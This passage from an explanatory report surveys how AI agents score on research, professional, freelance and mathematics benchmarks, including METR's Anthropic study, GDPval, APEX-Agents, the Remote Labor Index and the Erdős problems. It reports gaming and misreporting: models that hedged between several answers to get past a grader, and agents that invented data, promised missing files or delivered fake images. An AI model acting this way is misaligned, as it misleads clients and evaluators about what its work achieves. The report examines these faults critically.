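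Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. That is plausible, because even if the 16-minute horizon were doubled, the benchmark-based estimate would still be about 16 times as long. But the correction also affects how to interpret the short horizon, since an agent that fails because a researcher asked for something impossible hasn't shown a lack of skill. The cause of failure matters less to an employer, because colleagues also write unclear requests and tools also break in real work.

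#### Whose time counts

A larger part of the gap may come from how the two sources define a task's length. METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and as noted earlier, an expert might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI estimates the human effort needed for tasks that its own researchers set. If those estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, a one-hour task at OpenAI could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR considered what would follow if its measurements were "off by a factor of 10".

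A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. He is right that definitions don't explain the whole gap, and the messiness of real work is a likely cause of the rest. But he goes too far when he treats the full ratio as the amount by which tests exaggerate ability. His figures better support the conclusion that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace a day of an employee's work.

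### Are agents speeding up AI research?

Agents can speed up research even if they are unreliable on their own, as long as people can easily find and fix their mistakes. The strongest evidence that agents are speeding up research is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR could examine information including unreleased models' scores, measures of training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents and about 15 interviews.

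METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that the current pace is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models account for some of the difference from earlier estimates. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure when it added newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these internal models finished training between July and October. Outsiders who see only the public models therefore have less evidence that the pace has changed.

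#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace of improvement rose from 1.0 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the company would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stresses that the 80% is uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

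The 80% is also much harder to check than the 1.9. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove anything that wasn't public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the argument. One reason to trust METR is that the result seems to have surprised its team, which Mowshowitz writes had not expected substantial acceleration.

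Anthropic's staff are far more enthusiastic. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

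Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models that account for coding being only part of research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that each new line of code was as useful as an old one. If agents write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody needs, the true gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

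#### Other explanations

Naam reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding could be consistent with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, because training compute is only one input. Anthropic could also have bought better data, hired more researchers or run more experiments.

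Anthropic's accounts partly support METR on compute. By the figures given earlier, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about 2.2-fold from the first half of 2025 to the second, then 1.8-fold in the first half of 2026, so growth was rapid but did not accelerate. That spending includes the cost of serving customers and reflects price changes, so it doesn't show how much went into training.

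Naam suggests another cause, that Anthropic had been behind the leading models and was catching up. A company that is behind can sometimes move faster because others have already shown what works. METR itself says the index may exaggerate the improvement in general ability because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

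OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models since late 2024. That would be a 17% increase if the two indexes were equivalent, but they use different tests, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version.

OpenAI reported a sharp improvement in 2026 in how well its models predict text, which they learn to do in the first stage of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* says that the company attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI and Anthropic both saw faster progress on some measure, but OpenAI gives AI less of the credit for its own progress than METR gives AI for Anthropic's.

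AI assistance probably accounts for a real part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, the only outside group known to have examined the internal evidence in such depth, found several kinds of evidence that support this. The exact share is much less certain, because most of that evidence isn't public and the other possible causes acted at the same time.

OpenAI's researchers also value agents highly. In a survey, 101 staff said how much they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in response to a separate question, 30% of its compute. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence that researchers find agents useful than of how much agents speed up research.

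### Open-ended research

Most of the acceleration comes from people working with agents rather than from agents working alone. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

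In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two whole research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

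The original authors are well placed to judge because they know the question best, but they may favour an approach like their own. The study shows that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project and still produce research that specialists don't accept. A test that checked only whether the code ran would have missed this. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models.

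OpenAI's staff describe the same weakness in their agents. Some say the agents lack "research taste", the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, and produce poor material that people must check closely before using it in larger experiments. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. The September report found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

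That division of labour has begun to shift. OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, said that people came up with all the main ideas and AI helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

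These accounts come from a few people's memories, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea that emerged from a conversation. They also concern models released only about two months apart. One pretraining researcher still claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

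## How well do agents do the paid work of bankers, lawyers, consultants and freelancers?

Agents now do well on short office tasks with clear instructions, but they fail most larger projects that involve design, video or 3D models. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons. On APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the top score is 82.4%. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best agent matched the professional's work on 15.8% of projects.

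*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed all three tests in February. The table combines its figures with scores that the tests' developers published before and after the review.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other media |
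| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 in January 2026, 240 since September | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | About 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | An AI model with a rubric | Trained human evaluators |
| Standard for success | At least as good as a professional's work | Meets every criterion | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
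| First top score | 47.6% (2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Latest top score | 74% (February 2026) | 82.4% (late 2026, revised test) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

### GDPval: office tasks with the context supplied

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they picked the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and used that subset for its expert comparisons.

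One of the published tasks appears in full in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an independent rerun of the test. The agent plays the sound technician of a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan for concert venues. The request describes five musicians and their equipment. An agent might go about it like this:

1. It lists the equipment. There are four voice microphones, because the drummer sings and the bass player likes to talk to the audience, and five floor loudspeakers, one in front of each musician.
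2. It places the musicians. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience. The front of the stage is at the bottom of the page, so the bass player, who stands on stage right, belongs on the left of the drawing.
3. It numbers the loudspeakers anticlockwise from stage right and adds matching lists of inputs and outputs at the top.
4. It exports a PDF and checks that every label is legible.

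An agent that took "stage right" to mean the right side of the page would produce a neat plan with the band reversed left to right. A sound technician would probably notice at once, but a grader from another field might reward the tidy layout. That is a good reason to use graders from the same occupation, even though it makes the test slow and expensive.

#### Scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, with 47.6% wins or ties. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. That result predates all the leading models of late 2026.

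Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on GDPval tasks, but compares them with each other instead of with professionals. It reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1866 points, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1730. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that the newer model wins is:

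1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−136 ÷ 400)) = 69%

Models have therefore kept improving at these tasks. But a model could beat every other model and still lose to a professional, so the ratings don't show how far the figure has risen above 74%.

Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of its test. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped before checking its work properly.

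#### Occupations and common faults

In the original study, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't deliver. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

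GPT-5 made many of its formatting errors because it didn't look at the finished file. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn each page or slide into an image and inspect it, the share of agents that did so rose from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version after all. They rated about 26% bad and 3% catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost no more than 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. Even at that low rate, one such mistake could cost a firm more than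 it saves on many good reports.

### APEX-Agents: answers hidden in project files

To build APEX-Agents, Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out projects for five to ten days. One person played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner or analyst. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. The first version had 33 simulated projects, with an average of 166 files each. Some files are irrelevant to the task, so the agent must work out which ones matter.

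Other experts then did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch to check that they were possible. These tasks took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours the task writers had estimated.

Vidgen and colleagues publish one short task in full. It asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of KVUE, the stock-market symbol of the consumer health company Kenvue. The agent must take the share price from a valuation model in the project files, and the diluted earnings per share (profit divided by all the shares that might exist, including those promised to staff) from accounts with a particular date. The work might run like this, with invented figures:

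1. The agent searches the files and finds a spreadsheet with a discounted cash flow model, which values the company from its expected future cash. The implied share price is $24.00.
2. It opens the accounts with the right date and finds diluted earnings of $0.75 per share.
3. It divides $24.00 by $0.75 and replies "32.00".

If the agent used the basic earnings of $0.76 on the next line, it would answer 31.58 and fail. It would also fail if it used the market price or an older set of accounts. The arithmetic is trivial, so the task mostly tests whether the agent finds the right numbers. Other tasks take more analysis. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the agent must work out the present value of payments to shareholders if a company became a property investment trust.

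#### The first results

Gemini 3 Flash led in January 2026 with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. The best scores by job were 27.3% for banking, 25.9% for law and 22.7% for consulting. Given eight attempts at each task, the best model succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks. No model succeeded in all eight attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks.

Agents did five to seven percentage points worse when they had to produce a file instead of a written reply. Even the best model met none of the criteria in 40% of its runs. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) attributes many failures to agents that couldn't handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of information through a long task. It concludes that no model was ready to replace a professional from start to finish.

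The tasks may be harder for AI than ordinary work in these professions, because writers could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the model's mistakes. Those three models all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while the two leading models were ones that writers hadn't tested drafts on. This testing may not fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5. But 24.0% probably underestimates the share of everyday tasks that agents could do at the time.

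#### Why 24.0% and 82.4% are not comparable

Mercor now shows Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. The score is from version 1.1 of the test, which Mercor introduced in September 2026. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the changes, and Mercor's instructions for running the test, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, give the limit on steps. The right-hand column gives an estimate of each change's effect.

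| Change in version 1.1 | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Experts chose 80 tasks per job, where there had been 160, and checked that each has one correct answer | Higher |
| Mercor added missing information to the project files | Higher |
| Agents can use more of the software packages they often need | Higher |
| An answer that hedges between several possibilities earns nothing | Lower |
| Agents get 100 steps per task, down from 250 | Lower or none |

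The rule on hedging followed a discovery in July 2026 that models were raising their scores by giving several answers at once. Suppose the correct valuation is $12 million and an agent replies that it is $12 million using the median or $14 million using the mean. The old grader checked only whether the correct figure appeared, so it would have accepted this reply, even though a banker's client would still have to find out which figure to use. Under the new grader, some older models lost more than 20% on pass@1, while the newest models generally lost nothing.

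Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall, but they don't say by how much. Dropping hard tasks can't by itself explain a score of 82.4%. Gemini 3 Flash's 24.0% was equivalent to passing 115 of the 480 original tasks. If Mercor had kept all 115 among its 240 and changed nothing else, that model would have scored 48%. Better models, clearer tasks or both must account for the rest.

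Comparisons within one version are more reliable. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 30% on the original test, six points above the January leader. When Mercor introduced version 1.1 in September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%. Gemini 4 Argon later beat that by 13.8 points, well outside the margins of error, so the best agents have improved on these tasks since September.

Results also differ by job. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reported top scores of 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for banking and 76.7% for law, each from a different Gemini 4 model. Mercor doesn't label these as pass@1, but Argon's results for each job are consistent with its overall pass@1 of 82.4%. Consulting had the lowest top score in January and the highest in November. The changes to the tasks may partly explain this.

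The agents are still inconsistent. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model in September, solved only 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts. One reason is that agents don't always look for the information they need. Mercor told them that emails and messages might contain relevant instructions, such as a firm's usual way of calculating something. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, searched those messages in only about 15% of runs. Kimi K3 scored much better when it did search.

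#### Mercor's two roles

Mercor ranks AI models on APEX-Agents and also sells training data to the companies that make them. It offers "expert-built training data" on its leaderboard page and licenses more than 50,000 tasks, which it says the same network of experts built. Developers of foundation models provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

This creates a conflict of interest. A low score gives developers a reason to buy training data, and a later rise makes that data look effective. Training tasks written by the same experts may also closely resemble the test, so a model that practises on them could improve more at Mercor's tasks than at legal or banking work in general. Targeted training can have a large effect. Mercor (2026) reported that another company's training method raised the pass rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%.

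The download page for Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* restricts the data to evaluation and forbids training models on it. But anyone who accepts these conditions can download all 240 tasks with their answers and rubrics, so the ban relies on developers' honesty. Mercor says elsewhere that it keeps the full task set private to prevent training, which is hard to reconcile with the download. It had also already published the original 480 tasks and their answers in January.

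Publishing the tasks also lets outsiders inspect them and rerun the test, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version. An independent run could reveal a misreported score, but not whether a model had been trained on very similar tasks. Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that hedged their answers. Some of those models may have come from Mercor's own customers.

The other tests also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI's own models compete on its GDPval test, although a rival's model came first in the original study. Scale AI, which helped develop the Remote Labor Index, sells training data. But most tasks in both tests are private, which makes them harder to train on. For APEX-Agents, the most useful check would be a private set of tasks written by people who have no part in producing Mercor's training data.

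### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that people had already done for pay. Most were bought from freelancers on the website Upwork, who had earned an average of about $23,000 there. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished product. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raise the average to 29.

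Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement over detailed rubrics, which had failed in early trials because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

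#### A ring with a different stone

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three projects from the test. In one, a client has an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone and wants to see the same ring with a marquise cut, which is a long oval with pointed ends. The client provides a reference picture and a table of measurements. An agent might work through the project as follows:

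1. It studies the picture and measurements and rebuilds the ring as a 3D model.
2. It replaces the stone and reshapes the prongs, the small metal claws that hold it.
3. It produces realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.
4. A second agent inspects the files as a demanding client would, and the first agent corrects the problems it finds.

Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its crude, rounded prongs looked unprofessional on closer inspection. The Center for AI Safety says a client wouldn't accept it. The project has no single correct answer for an agent to look up. The client is paying for the ring's appearance, so one badly shaped part can spoil the whole delivery.

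#### Failures and successes in 2025

Manus, an agent made by Butterfly Effect, had the highest score in October 2025, with 2.5%, or six projects. The freelancers had earned $1,720 in total for those six, or about $290 each, less than half the value of the average project.

Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliveries had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for an eight-minute one. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

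The few successes included separating a singer's voice from the music, making sound effects for a video game, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts. In most of these, the agent could produce the result as text or code, or get it directly from an image or audio tool. Agents struggled with architecture, games and other projects where they had to look at their own work, operate it and correct mistakes.

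#### The rise to 15.8%

By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The difference appears to come from the number of projects scored, since 16.1% fits 35 successes out of 218 and 15.8% fits 38 out of 240. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 4 models.

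The harness also improved between 2025 and 2026. The first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. Agents in the 2026 runs had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. Some of the rise from 2.5% must come from these changes, but more time and software alone did little for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in the newest harness, so most of the gap between them probably comes from the models. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run.

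This test still needs human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it would be useful for comparing them, but its scores would badly overstate how much freelance work they can do.

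A bathroom redesign shows how an AI judge could be fooled. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the model to notice, and many agents can't yet operate 3D software reliably. Similarly, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon who compared agents with 48 professionals had earlier found that the agents sometimes filled gaps in their work with invented data. Invented data and fake images are harder for a client to notice than missing work, and can go unnoticed until someone relies on them.

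### Why the scores differ so much

#### Media and design files

The type of output probably accounts for most of the gap between agents' results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which language models do best. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often require a video, a 3D model or a piece of music. For these, the agent must judge how its work looks or sounds, often in software designed for skilled people using a mouse.

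The harness may explain part of this weakness. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index runs on Linux, where agents can't use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360 and must use less capable alternatives. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harnesses for all three tests held the models back, at least in the versions they reviewed.

#### Size of the project

A project that takes a person 29 hours isn't necessarily much harder for an agent than one that takes seven. The Center for AI Safety grouped freelance projects by how long they had taken people and found that agents did no worse on the long ones. Agents can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art or programming, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

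On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fall as tasks get longer. This may be because its tasks are more alike, so a longer one mainly gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Brand and Burnham also note that long projects aren't always valuable. The average freelance project cost about $600, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

#### The standard for acceptance

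An agent's success rate depends as much on how many things it must get right as on how strictly each one is graded. APEX-Agents averages about four criteria per task, and a correct reply can pass even if a client would find it badly written. A freelance project may have several files that must all look professional and agree with each other. If an agent gets each part right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will succeed on 66% of four-part tasks but 35% of ten-part ones.

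Office work can also be demanding in this way. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents handle 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files in total and must notice issues that the client has missed. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, 10.8%, yet it scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents. Surge sells training data, so it too benefits when models appear to need more training. Still, the two scores show that a model can do well on one test of professional work and fail most of another, even when neither involves video or design.

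#### Supplied context

GDPval supplies the context with each request, and results got worse when OpenAI supplied less. The shorter requests were 42% of the original length and left out details, such as where to find certain data or how to format the result, that GPT-5 struggled to work out for itself.

In APEX-Agents, the agent must always search for context, which helps explain why the first scores were so much lower than on GDPval even though the tasks are shorter. Freelance briefs are closer to GDPval because the client usually sends the necessary files, so a lack of context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

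### Why a high score would not mean a whole job

Brand and Burnham conclude that agents that improve on these tests should also become more useful in practice, but that even very high scores wouldn't show that agents can take over whole jobs. In all three tests, as in GDPval, the agent delivers its work once and can't ask the client questions. The tests also mostly leave out the company policies and strategy that professionals work within.

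The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing complete pieces of paid work, because its projects are real and freelancers often start with little background. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An agent that completed every project could still be worse than people at the kinds of remote work it excludes.

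The review dates from February 2026, when the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents. The large gains since then don't weaken its main argument, because that argument is about the tasks themselves and not how many of them agents can do. The gains do make it more relevant what Brand and Burnham predict for high scores, which is that professionals will spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. A lawyer could then give an agent a contract search that used to take two hours, but would still have to find out what the client wants, decide which contracts matter and take responsibility for the advice.

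## How far have agents come in science, medicine and customer service?

Agents have gone furthest in mathematics, where one agent with one prompt can sometimes solve a problem that had been open for decades. In the laboratory, agents can plan experiments for robots to run, but people still choose the goal and set up the work. In medicine, they take histories and suggest diagnoses, usually with a clinician responsible for the decision. In customer service, they handle at least half of conversations at some companies. The evidence is strongest for mathematics. In the other fields, much of it comes from simulations, single studies and companies' own figures.

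### Mathematics

#### A trial with a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of these problems, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did with one attempt at each of the 68, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model proved or disproved the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

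People chose the problems, built the harness and made sure the Lean statements matched what Erdős had asked. The agent did the rest without human help. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 older mathematics papers, run calculations and hand parts of the work to other agents.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, each in 15 to 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at these five problems.

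| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three extra solutions each cost more than $300, so the spending limit lowered the official score. But even with a bigger budget, Astra solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, though no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failed attempts, and nobody knew in advance which problems Astra would solve.

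The trial probably underestimates how often Astra can find the key idea, because writing a proof in Lean is a large project in itself. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in a plane, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Other people and models have since solved more of the problems on the list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks them, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

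#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups, each with a main result and sometimes further consequences or a second proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and chose to publish results for roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the company claims a full solution in 63% of the 372 cases and a solution to special cases in another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

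The agent seems to have done most of this work by itself. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report in Scientific American that nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000 per result, similar to the cost of Astra's successes on the Erdős problems.

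People had some part in it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure. One is a result about the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited to make it readable. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. Who thought of the questions is also unclear. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some questions so specific that they suspect the model came up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

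#### How many of the manuscripts have people or computers checked?

About 156 of the 372 main results (42%) came with a Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more, but Infobae still reported 42% on 29 November. There seems to be no published count of how many manuscripts independent mathematicians have read and accepted.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

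Experts could not have read all 722 in a day, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

A test on other OpenAI papers supports that expectation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. If these papers all contained mistakes, papers on less prominent problems probably contain many too.

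Asking another AI model to review a proof doesn't reliably solve this. In another case from the same notes, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Poor writing slows human checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

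Peer-reviewed journals have accepted AI proofs from the start-up Axiom Math, which pairs a proof that people can read with a Lean version. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports the company's claim that its system sometimes produces a complete, verified proof of an open problem in about 24 hours without help.

#### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims. If a theorem is supposed to cover every whole number but its Lean version covers only even ones, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker claim.

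Such mistakes are common even in careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated statements from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean. After people had written and reviewed all 50 translations, AI models found mistakes in 11. The paper also reports 511 corrections to mistranslations in FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements.

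On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside review of the release, judged whether some of the statements were faithful but didn't run or fully check the Lean files. Checking the statements is far quicker than reading whole proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of AI-written results in which the statements a person must read made up only a small fraction of the checked proof.

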